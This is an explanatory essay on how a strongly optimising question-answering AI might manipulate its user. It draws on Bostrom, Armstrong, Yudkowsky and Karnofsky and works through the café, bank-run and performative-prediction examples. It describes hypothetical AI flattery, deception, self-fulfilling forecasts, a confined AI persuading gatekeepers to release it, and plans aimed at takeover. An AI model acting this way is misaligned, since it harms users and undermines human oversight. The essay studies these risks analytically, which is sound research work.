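# How a Strongly Optimising Oracle Can Manipulate Its User, and What Might Prevent It

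## What an oracle is and what it means for one to optimise

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. A user, whom some authors call the operator, reads each answer and decides what to do about it. The proposed systems would answer questions on any subject, with abilities well beyond those of human experts, whereas a pocket calculator fits the definition only for arithmetic. Theoretical computer scientists use the word for something unrelated, an imaginary black box that solves any instance of a given problem in one step.

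Much of the debate about oracles concerns how they choose their answers. An open question has an enormous number of possible replies, so an oracle needs some standard for choosing one. If that standard depends on how the user reacts, a reply can meet it by informing the user or by playing on the user's fears, vanity or ignorance. Researchers disagree about how likely such manipulation is, and they have proposed several restrictions that might prevent it.

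### Where the proposal came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, described how people kept reinventing the idea that a superintelligence would not need any goals if it answered questions instead of acting on its own. He replied that answering well already takes optimisation, because good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible responses and some process has to find them.

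*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper by Armstrong, describes two main attractions of the proposal. Confinement removes the physical routes by which a system could do harm, since a machine with no access to manufacturing cannot build the means to escape. The proposal also makes agreement easier. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts by itself, but all of them could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

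Armstrong did not think this settled the matter, because the oracle can still send text, and text can persuade people. He cited five role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked three of the gatekeepers into letting him out, although each would have earned ten dollars by refusing. A few informal games between humans are weak evidence about AI systems, but they do suggest that restricting a system to text is not much of a barrier in itself.

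Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares oracles with two other types of system. According to Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a "genie" carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range objectives without waiting for commands. Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, and that anyone prepared to confine a genie tightly might do better to stop it from acting at all and ask it for blueprints. But he also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle, for example, can supply a plan that people then carry out step by step. In his view, the types differ far more in how people might control them than in what they can eventually bring about, and their order of safety is less obvious than it seems.

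### Agents, tools and oracles

An agent selects actions and carries them out, like a self-driving car that works out a route and then drives it. A tool works out the route but only displays it. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example, writing that it scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

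Karnofsky described agents and tools as two-step programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other options that scored well. He distinguished tools from oracles because the authors he had read treated an oracle as an agent locked in a box. Bostrom used the term more loosely, allowing an oracle to be either a tool without goals or a goal-directed agent that can act only through its answers. The looser usage is more convenient because it leaves open how the system computes its answers. Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's account of that computation in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012).

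Much depends on exactly what is scored. Consider a route planner that replies in sentences. Its designers could have it score routes by travel time and then describe the best one in a fixed format. Or they could have it score the sentences themselves, by how soon a driver who reads them will probably arrive. The first design gives persuasive wording no advantage, because it scores only routes. Under the second, "the bridge is closed" can be the top-scoring reply even when the bridge is open, if it gets a stubborn driver to take a faster road.

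Grace, in *Superintelligence 16*, draws the same distinction with a program that looks for ways to produce paperclips. If it searches for a plan the user could follow, it ranks a highly productive plan first even when the plan sounds so bad that nobody would adopt it. A program that searches for something to say to the user also ranks its options by how persuasive they are. Grace adds that a user could still overlook something perverse in a plan from the first kind of search, but that search would not have favoured plans that hide it.

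### Objectives, search and argmax

The objective is the quantity that a system, or the people training it, use to score the possibilities. For the route planner, it might be travel time, where shorter is better. An oracle that answers only yes or no can use a simple objective, the probability of being right. But an open-ended question, such as why a bank failed, has many truthful answers. Bostrom noted that for such questions the system also needs some measure of which answer is most informative or appropriate.

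Search means generating candidates and comparing their scores. Karnofsky wrote the simplest version as a short program, which Yudkowsky reproduces. The program goes through the possible actions one at a time, predicts and scores each action's outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score so far. After checking them all, it reports the action it kept.

Mathematicians call the result of this procedure the argmax. Let A be the set of candidates and U an objective that assigns each candidate a number. Then

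argmax U(a), with a ranging over A,

is the candidate that has the highest number. Suppose three routes take 42, 35 and 50 minutes, and the objective is the travel time with a minus sign in front. The maximum is −35; the argmax is the second route. Anything the objective leaves out has no influence on the choice. If the second route passes a school at closing time and the objective counts only minutes, the second route still wins.

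Practical systems rarely examine every candidate. Yudkowsky suggests that a route planner would more likely use a method such as A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend first. Faster variants guarantee only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest. Finding the best candidate can be very hard even when scoring each one is easy. Counting the moves in a Rubik's Cube solution is easy, for example, but Yudkowsky says researchers took about thirty years to show that one position requires 20 moves and then to write a program that solves every position in at most 20.

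Optimisation is a matter of degree. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score. It can be measured in bits, and picking the best of 1,024 candidates applies ten bits. An optimising oracle is one whose answers say what they do because of such selection.

### Optimisation at answer time and in training

Selection can happen at two moments. The route planner optimises at answer time. When it receives a request, it compares candidates for that request and discards the worse ones.

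In training, the candidates are versions of the system itself. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. They repeatedly score its outputs and adjust the values to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The finished system may then answer in a single pass without comparing possible answers, but its answers will still have whatever features earned high scores. For example, a route planner trained on drivers' star ratings would tend to describe routes in ways drivers like, even though no step in the running program searches for a likeable description.

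This matters for Karnofsky's proposal, which he limited to systems where programmers can separate the calculation from what happens next. Programmers can do this in a system that runs an explicit search at answer time, by replacing "execute" with "display". They usually can't do it in a trained network, because training shaped how the network presents an answer along with everything else.

Selection also happens outside the training run. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. A company may train one only on short-term measures. But if its staff then retrain it, tune its settings and keep whichever version raises profits, they may still select for strategies that make money by changing users over months.

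Present language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, receive most of their optimisation in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, scoring it by the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Users' reactions do not affect this score. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, developers fit a reward function to those ratings, and the model trains against that function. Other rewards are based on results, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. Rewards based on ratings depend directly on a reader's reaction, while rewards based on results do so only when the result itself depends on a person, as a completed sale does.

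A basic language model does little searching when it answers. It writes one fragment of text after another, drawing each from a range of likely continuations, and never compares whole answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, first write out extended working, where they can try an approach, check it and drop it. Developers can also have a model write many answers and use a scoring program to choose among them. Both kinds of optimisation therefore apply, in proportions that vary from one product to another. A language model that only replies in a chat window is an oracle by this definition, but the same model with access to a browser and an email account is an agent.

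### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. A workable one is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or by concealment, instead of by giving good reasons. Some researchers use a narrower definition that requires concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns chatbot users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. The broader definition also covers flattery that the user partly recognises as such.

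Suppose someone asks an oracle whether to fly to a meeting or take the train. If the oracle lists times and prices, it informs the user. If it recommends the train because the trip to the airport adds two hours, and gives figures the user can check, it is using rational persuasion. If it gives a wrong departure time because its timetable is outdated, it makes an honest error. If its data contain the right time but it gives the wrong one because that gets the user to take the train, it deceives the user. And if it tells a nervous flyer about recent plane crashes to the same end, it manipulates the user even though everything it says is true. The plane-crash case comes from Carroll and colleagues, who treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

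They also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves the victim's judgement intact but removes every acceptable option except one. Other boundaries are less clear. Graphic pictures of smoking-related disease may work on a smoker's emotions without giving any new information, yet few people would firmly call them manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues sort the competing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions, through the user's behaviour or state of mind, to the reward. The system may not exploit such a path, because training may be too short or the system too weak. The incentive depends on how easily the system can influence people and how long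 a period the reward covers. For example, a long series of recommendations might make someone an addict, though a single one cannot.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is much of what separates manipulation from persuasion, because people who do not notice an influence cannot consent to it or resist it. Covertness is hard to measure, because users may misunderstand the system and asking them whether it influenced them nudges them towards saying yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

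Harm is even harder to define. One definition compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the system had not acted. This requires judging what would have happened otherwise and which changes are bad. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation is too broad, although it avoids that judgement. It would include a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to change what students believe, even if the students asked for that.

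Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about theory of mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible. The definition is meant to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidental manipulation. One test they describe is to change how a system's actions affect the world and observe whether its behaviour adapts. If a system stopped flattering users once flattery no longer won approval, that would be evidence that the flattery had served the objective.

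Manipulative answers can appear without even this thin kind of intent. Novels and internet text contain a lot of manipulation, and a model that learns to predict such text can reproduce it. Training on ratings can also produce manipulation. Suppose two versions of a system give the same wrong answer, one hesitantly and one confidently. Raters who cannot check the answer prefer the confident version, and training moves the system towards it. After many rounds, the system exploits its readers' habit of trusting confidence, although no developer planned this and no step in the program represents the reader. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

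## The argument that an optimising oracle will work on its user

An oracle's answers can become manipulative even if the system has no ill will towards its user and no wish for power. The argument for expecting this rests on five premises:

1. Some process selects the oracle's answers for a high score.
2. The score depends partly on how the user reacts.
3. Some answers raise the score by changing the user instead of informing them.
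4. A capable system models its user well enough to find such answers.
5. Nothing in the objective counts against those answers.

If all five hold, the oracle gives whichever answer scores highest, whether it is honest or manipulative. An honest answer may still score highest, but the process doesn't favour it for being honest.

### The choice as a formula

Call a possible answer a, the state of the world w, and the user's reaction r(a). The reaction includes whatever the user believes, feels and does after reading the answer. With U as the objective, the oracle gives the answer

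a* = argmax E[U(w, r(a))], with a ranging over all possible answers.

E stands for expected value, the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each. In this formula an answer can affect the score only through the user, and U depends on the user's reaction, regardless of how the answer produced it. Telling the user something true and useful is one way to get a high-scoring reaction, and frightening them may be another.

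Now hold the reaction constant, so that it is the same r₀ whatever the oracle writes. U(w, r₀) doesn't depend on the answer at all, so every answer ties, including gibberish. A designer who takes the reaction out therefore has to put some other standard in, such as a measure V of how well the content of the answer matches the facts:

a* = argmax E[V(w, a)].

Under V, "the bridge is closed" scores well only if the bridge is closed.

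Many objectives mix the two. Suppose a café owner asks an oracle whether she should open a second branch. Local rents have doubled, and the branch would probably lose money. The oracle's objective is the sum of two scores from 0 to 10, one for how fully the answer covers the facts that matter and one for the rating she will probably give it. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Coverage | Predicted rating | Total | Total with every rating fixed at 5 |
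| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Probably not. At current rents the branch would lose money for three years. Here are the figures." | 9 | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| "It depends on the site. Ask an accountant." | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| "Your café has grown every year, and most owners who expanded say they would do it again." | 4 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The answer about growth scores one point higher than the frank answer. Both of its statements can be true, but it leaves out the rents and plays on her pride. If the rating is fixed at 5, the frank answer scores four points higher.

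Small changes to the set-up reverse the result. If the oracle could not predict which answers she would like, it would predict the same rating for all three and give the frank one, so a failure of premise 4 has the same effect as fixing the reaction. If the objective multiplies the rating by a weight k, the flattering answer beats the frank one only when 4 + 9k > 9 + 3k, that is, when k is above five-sixths. If the designers deducted two points for omitting a decisive fact, premise 5 would be false, and the flattering answer would drop to 11 and lose.

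### User maximization

Yudkowsky named the mistake "user maximization". The entry with that title on Arbital, a website where he and others explained alignment concepts, warns designers that telling an AI to optimise some quantity X means telling it to optimise the user if X includes an interaction with the user.

The example in the entry is an AI that chooses its policy p, a rule for what to do in each situation, to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. That sentence has two readings. Let i(p) be whatever instructions the user ends up giving when the AI follows policy p, and let i₀ be the instruction the user has already given. The AI might compute either

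argmax P(the AI carries out i(p)) or argmax P(the AI carries out i₀), with p ranging over policies.

Suppose a manager asks the AI to find out why staff keep leaving, and the AI has a 40% chance of succeeding. The AI could remark that such questions rarely have clear answers and offer a list of last year's leavers instead. If the manager settles for the list, the AI's chance of carrying out its instructions rises to 99%. The remark more than doubles the score if the formula uses i(p), but doesn't raise it if the formula uses i₀, because the original question is still unanswered. Arbital describes this as the difference between a variable inside the formula and a constant outside it.

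Yudkowsky states the broader principle in *User manipulation*. If an advanced AI has any goal that involves steps passing through its users or programmers, then by default it has an incentive to optimise those people. The words "by default" leave room for a design that removes the incentive.

Fixing the instruction is one such design, but the manager may realise an hour later that the question was a bad one, and an AI that maximises its chance of carrying out i₀ has no incentive to follow a revised instruction. A usable system needs a rule for which changes of instruction count. That rule would have to separate a user's own change of mind from one the AI induced, which is much the same problem as separating persuasion from manipulation.

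### What four objectives reward

The kind of manipulation to expect depends on what the objective measures. The most familiar measure is the user's rating, which rewards flattery, confidence and agreement. Ratings would be harmless if people reliably preferred what helped them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues tested whether they do in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, where 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions with plans from language models. They recorded both how well people did with each plan and which plans people preferred, and concluded that training a model on preferences is misaligned with helping its users. Their result shows that optimising for high ratings can produce different plans from optimising for helpfulness. It doesn't show manipulation, because a plan can be likeable and useless without manipulating anyone.

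The gap could be much wider with a more powerful system. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) considered the rule that a summary of a plan is good if people in the future would agree that it was good. One plan that satisfies the rule is to take over the world and alter people's minds until they agree.

An oracle scored on the user's understanding would choose the answer that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality. It could still manipulate the user, because it can improve the match by changing reality as well as by correcting beliefs. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. This makes the forecast accurate and removes the disease at no cost. Milder distortions can also raise the score. A person with a few simple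 beliefs is easier to keep correct than a curious one, so the oracle benefits from discouraging curiosity. If understanding is measured by a quiz, the oracle benefits from coaching the user for it.

A third possibility is to score the oracle on whether users report that its advice worked. The oracle can then recommend goals so modest that nobody could fail to reach them, or describe success in advance so loosely that nearly any result qualifies. It also gets no credit for advice that people abandon halfway. Armstrong imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. The people carrying it out would stop after a death or two, so a search that takes their behaviour into account would rank the plan low and favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Armstrong added that almost any plan goes better with a superintelligent adviser supervising it, so this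 scoring also favours plans that keep people coming back for advice.

Finally, if designers score the oracle on the share of questions it answers correctly, it can raise its score by influencing what people ask. According to Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, one of Bostrom's concerns about oracles is that their responses might steer users towards easy, useless questions. *Dreams of Friendliness* describes an extreme case in which the universe is full of tiny users asking tiny questions.

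In the discussion under Karnofsky's 2012 critique, one reader objected that an oracle has no incentive to influence future questions if its objective covers only the current one. That is correct for such an oracle, but the incentive returns if a training process, or a company choosing between versions, adds up scores over a long series of questions.

### "It just answers questions"

The objection to premise 1 is that an oracle needs no goals. Yudkowsky answered it in 2008. He thought it came from how answering a question feels to a person. Someone who hears "what time is it?" glances at a watch and says "7:30" without any sense of wanting something. But the reply depends on a brain that evolution shaped, a well-designed watch, the money to buy it, and the skill of turning the head, learned in infancy. The person doesn't see the selection that produced all this. Yudkowsky wrote that one can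 refuse to call any of it a goal, but the optimisation still has to be there.

This establishes premise 1 for any oracle worth consulting, but not premise 2. A process that compares answers with the facts is also optimising, and it can do that without taking into account what the reader will do next. Karnofsky complained that the passage was vague and didn't explain why a powerful optimiser couldn't run as a tool, as ordinary software does.

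The programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn had tried to fill that gap in an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He suggested that an oracle could have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system contains subroutines that maximise something. Karnofsky replied that he had heard this argument repeatedly and that it had never made sense to him, except for programs that rewrite their own code or collect their own data. He had a point about subroutines, since changing someone's opinion does not help a subroutine calculate faster. But a goal of accuracy could lead an oracle to influence people, because announcing a forecast can help to make it true.

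### Karnofsky's tool and the step that reports to the user

Karnofsky's proposal directly challenges premise 2. In an email of 18 May 2011, he wrote out a short search program with separate functions for turning the user's request into a scoring rule, predicting outcomes from a fixed body of data, and reporting the winning action with its predicted consequences. He thought that only the prediction function needed to go beyond what humans and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn named that function.

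In his 2012 critique, the relevant part of which is reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky concluded that such a program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect trickery when the program presents its results, because neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

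Yudkowsky answered that the program left four hard parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining that plan. The last part alone could defeat the design. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can check that the protein will fold as promised. After a dozen answers they can't check, people will ask for plans they can understand, and the programmers will add understandability to the score. The program will then choose explanations by their predicted effect on somebody's beliefs, which makes premise 2 true again.

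Armstrong thought the summary was nearly the whole problem. An efficient plan will consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, not an explicit instruction to "kill all humans", so people will have to judge it by the system's own description. They can't fix the descriptions by comparing several and choosing the best, because they don't understand the plans being described. Training on toy problems would help a little, but it wouldn't guarantee good descriptions of plans that affect the whole future of humanity.

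These replies show that designers will be tempted to score the reader's reaction, but not that they have to. A program can instead present every plan in the same fixed format, or score an explanation by how completely it covers the plan, though either method makes the output somewhat harder to read. For some tasks, the objective doesn't depend on the user's reaction. A commenter on Armstrong's post described a system that receives a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, scores higher the sooner it produces a correct proof or disproof, and returns to its initial state after each problem.

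Advice about human affairs is harder to score in this way. Another commenter pointed out that if the scoring rule leaves out how people will respond, designers lose the most natural measure of a good plan, which is what happens after someone receives it. They also lose a safeguard. If a system predicts its operators' reactions, a plan to kill everyone scores badly because the operators would refuse to carry it out.

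There is a partial way out, which is to score a plan on the assumption that the user follows it. Let p(a) be the probability that the user follows plan a, V(a) the value of the outcome if they do, and V₀ the value if they ignore it. The ordinary expected score is

p(a)V(a) + (1 − p(a))V₀ = V₀ + p(a)(V(a) − V₀).

An oracle that maximises this quantity gains from anything that raises p(a), honest or otherwise. The better the plan looks compared with doing nothing, the more the oracle gains from making the user more likely to follow it. If V₀ is zero, a plan worth 100 that the user has a 30% chance of following scores 30, while a plan worth 60 with a 90% chance scores 54. Ranking by V(a) alone puts the plan worth 100 first and does not reward persuasion.

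In Karnofsky's program, which of these scores is used depends on what the prediction function predicts. A commenter on the reprint noted that the function might predict what happens if humans carry out an action, or what happens if the computer outputs it. Only the prediction about output has to include the reader. Whether premise 2 holds depends on this difference, which a programmer could easily miss. Predicting what happens if humans carry out the action is safer, but it can still allow manipulation through the content of a plan, for instance if one of its steps is to come back every week for further advice.

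Karnofsky later gave the distinction between tools and agents less weight. Karnofsky (2016) announced a change of view on AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave his reasons in a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, and thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also guessed that it would usually be possible to see how a program reaches its results, but deep learning seemed to make this extremely hard. And he would have expected AI researchers to use the tool argument against *Superintelligence* if it were decisive, but he had not seen them do so. He concluded that the tool approach was more likely to prove infeasible than he had thought, but not that it was hopeless.

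That seems about right for premise 2, which depends on the oracle's design. Programmers can make the premise false when they write the scoring rule themselves, but they have much less control when a network learns how to answer from people's ratings.

### The pull towards scoring results

Designers who could leave the user out of the objective may still have commercial reasons to include the user. Gwern argues that customers pay for results. People want driving directions so that they can arrive, for example. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

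Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

There is also a technical argument besides the economic one. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can decline to act, and it can also choose which data to learn from and how to use its computing time. So the best agent should equal or beat the best tool. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance, not safety. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. Converting a tool into an agent is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. Tallinn suggested it would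 take only a main loop that keeps calling the predictor to maximise some explicit goal, and Karnofsky agreed this was probably true.

A fully autonomous system has less need to persuade anyone to carry out its plans. The incentive to persuade is strongest when a company scores the system on results but a person still has to act on its advice. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to choosing recommendations with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A system trained to predict is scored on how well it matches the viewer's choice, whereas one trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded according to what the viewer does, so it can get more reward by changing the viewer. A company can therefore make premise 2 true of a product that began without it, and competitors have reason to follow if the new version makes more money.

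### Whether people are movable and predictable enough

Premise 3 requires only that some answers work on the user. This is hard to dispute for open-ended text, because people have used flattery and fear to persuade one another throughout recorded history. Yudkowsky compared the human mind to an old version of Windows that hasn't had recent security patches. The comparison exaggerates how easily text can control a person, but the premise doesn't require control. In the café example, a little wounded or gratified pride is enough. The premise is weaker when the permitted answers are shorter, since a bare "yes" or "no" leaves little room for such techniques.

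Premise 4 is a claim about ability, and Karnofsky doubted a strong version of it. He wrote to Tallinn that no level of intelligence might be enough to predict people with much precision, just as humans can't predict exactly what an insect will do. Tallinn argued that either the proposed tool was safe only because it fell well below human level in some crucial ability, such as modelling people, or it was a full oracle that only looked safe because they were considering narrow uses.

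An oracle can manipulate its user with only rough averages, such as the fact that most people rate a compliment above a criticism. It doesn't have to predict the user's every thought. Its predictions do need some accuracy, though. If the oracle had predicted a rating of 7 for its flattering answer instead of 9, that answer would have scored 11 and the café owner would have seen the rent figures.

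A trained system may not need an explicit user model, because training on ratings can give it habits that influence readers, such as sounding confident. In experiments, language models have also learned to single out susceptible users, which further supports the premise. The premise should become more likely to hold as systems improve.

### Systems that hold good values

Premise 5 holds by default for any narrow objective. A score based on star ratings, for example, counts nothing else. Designers could add a penalty for manipulation, but they would have to define manipulation, and an optimiser will favour any form of it that the definition misses. A penalty for false statements would not apply to the answer that flattered the café owner, since both of its sentences could be true.

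Some alignment researchers think a system works against its scoring rule in this way because of a bad design. They distinguish a system that seeks high evaluations from one that holds values and chooses by them. For example, a doctor who wants a high recorded recovery rate has a reason to look for ways to raise it, including false entries. A doctor who wants her patients to recover has no such reason, because a false entry would not make them well.

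In the same way, a system that cares about some outcome will not search for inputs that fool its own evaluator, because being fooled would get it less of that outcome, though it may still make mistakes. Its values also don't have to give the right verdict on every conceivable plan, as a scoring rule must when a search runs over all of them, because the system never considers most plans. These researchers can accept premise 3, that manipulative answers exist, and still deny that a well-made system would search for them. They also deny premise 5, since the system's values would count against such answers.

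This is a persuasive criticism of scoring an oracle by its user's reactions, and it supports the five-premise argument for oracles scored that way. It does not fully reassure us about other oracles, because it only covers manipulation of the system's evaluator, and the user may not be the evaluator. An oracle that values its user's contentment can flatter the user without fooling itself, because the flattery does make the user content. To protect the user, the oracle would have to value the user's ability to judge things well, and value it enough to accept disappointing the user.

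Critics also ask how developers would instil the right values. Slightly wrong values would guide a search as effectively as the right ones, and a very capable system would pursue them as hard. If developers try to instil values by rewarding answers that people rate highly, the selection described in premises 1 and 2 already operates while the values are forming. The system might come to care about informing people, pleasing them, or some mixture of the two, and its behaviour would look the same in each case until informing people conflicted with pleasing them.

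## Predictions that change what they predict

Even if an oracle is scored only on accuracy, and its objective doesn't mention the user, its score can depend on how the user reacts, which is premise 2 of the argument. Many questions concern what people will do, and people who read a forecast may act on it. The facts that determine the score then depend partly on the oracle's answer. The bridge question didn't have this problem, because drivers couldn't close the bridge by reading that it was closed.

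Performative predictions, meaning those that change the probability of the predicted event when they are announced, are common. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples with opposite effects. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

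In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Herbert Simon answered him in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, by using theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence an event and still turn out right (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). None of them asked whether a forecaster who wants a high score would choose to give that forecast.

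### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score by announcing q. It is strictly proper if every other announcement gives a worse expected score.

Let p be the announced probability. The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Developers use this rule in the first stage of training a language model. The quadratic rule pays

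An oracle that reports probability p for an event scores 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the event happens, and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not.

Suppose the true probability is 80%. A forecaster who announces 80% earns 0.92 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't, which averages 0.68. One who announces 100% earns 1 or −1, which averages 0.60.

A little algebra shows where the reward for honesty comes from. The expected quadratic score equals

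[q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)².

The bracket measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 for an even chance to 1 for a certainty. The last term is a penalty for being wrong. If the forecaster cannot affect q, the bracket is constant and the forecaster can improve the score only by shrinking the penalty, which honesty reduces to zero. But a forecaster who can affect q can also raise the score by making the event more predictable.

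Under any other strictly proper rule, the expected score for an honest forecast is also a convex (bowl-shaped) function of q, so it is highest at one extreme or the other.

### The reaction function

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens to these incentives when forecasts are performative. The paper describes the world's response with a reaction function f, where f(p) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces probability p. It assumes that the oracle knows f and the people asking the question do not.

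A fixed point is a prediction p with f(p) = p, where f(p) is what the oracle believes after announcing p. The prediction is therefore still correct after it is announced. Fixed points can be treated as the standard of honesty, since they are the only predictions that match the oracle's belief after the announcement. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. For a yes-or-no question, the graph of f is an unbroken curve from the left side of a unit square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

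A prediction is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score when one counts its own effects, that is, if it is

argmax S(p, f(p)), with p ranging over all announcements,

where S(p, q) is the expected score for announcing p when the probability is q. The term comes from Perdomo and colleagues, whose framework is more general. They consider a predictive model with adjustable values θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people start using the model. The performative risk of the model is its average error on D(θ), on the data it helped to create. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is.

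### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the fixed points. The table gives the quadratic scores for them and for two dishonest announcements.

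| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Predictability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

Announcing 100% scores higher than any other forecast. Compared with an honest 90%, it gains 0.078 because the run becomes more predictable, and loses only 0.006 because it overstates the run's probability. An oracle that maximises its score therefore announces that a run is certain and largely causes it, although announcing 10% would have left the bank with a 90% chance of avoiding one. The oracle does this without aiming to harm the bank, because its score leaves out the depositors' losses. Even among honest forecasts, a 90% chance of a run scores the same as a 10% chance.

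The overall result is the same under the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who announces 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points under that rule, so the oracle stops short of certainty. It gets its best expected score by announcing about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

The lie is small in both cases. A newspaper that checked the oracle's record would find that runs happened a little less often than forecast, and might conclude the oracle was well calibrated. Most of the damage comes from which future the oracle selected, and comparing forecasts with outcomes does not measure that.

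### How often honesty loses

The bank run example has three fixed points and a made-up reaction, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is more general. Their Proposition 1 shows that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is a reaction function for which that fixed point is the only one, announcements have a dampened effect, and some other announcement still scores higher.

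In a world where every announced probability comes true, an oracle is never wrong. It therefore picks the most predictable future, and announcing 100% beats announcing 60%. Suppose instead that the effect is slightly weaker, and the actual probability falls back a tenth of the way from the announced figure towards 60%. Only a forecast of 60% is then exactly right, and it earns 0.52. Announcing 100% makes the event 96% likely and earns 0.92, because the loss from being slightly wrong is much smaller than the gain from making the event more predictable.

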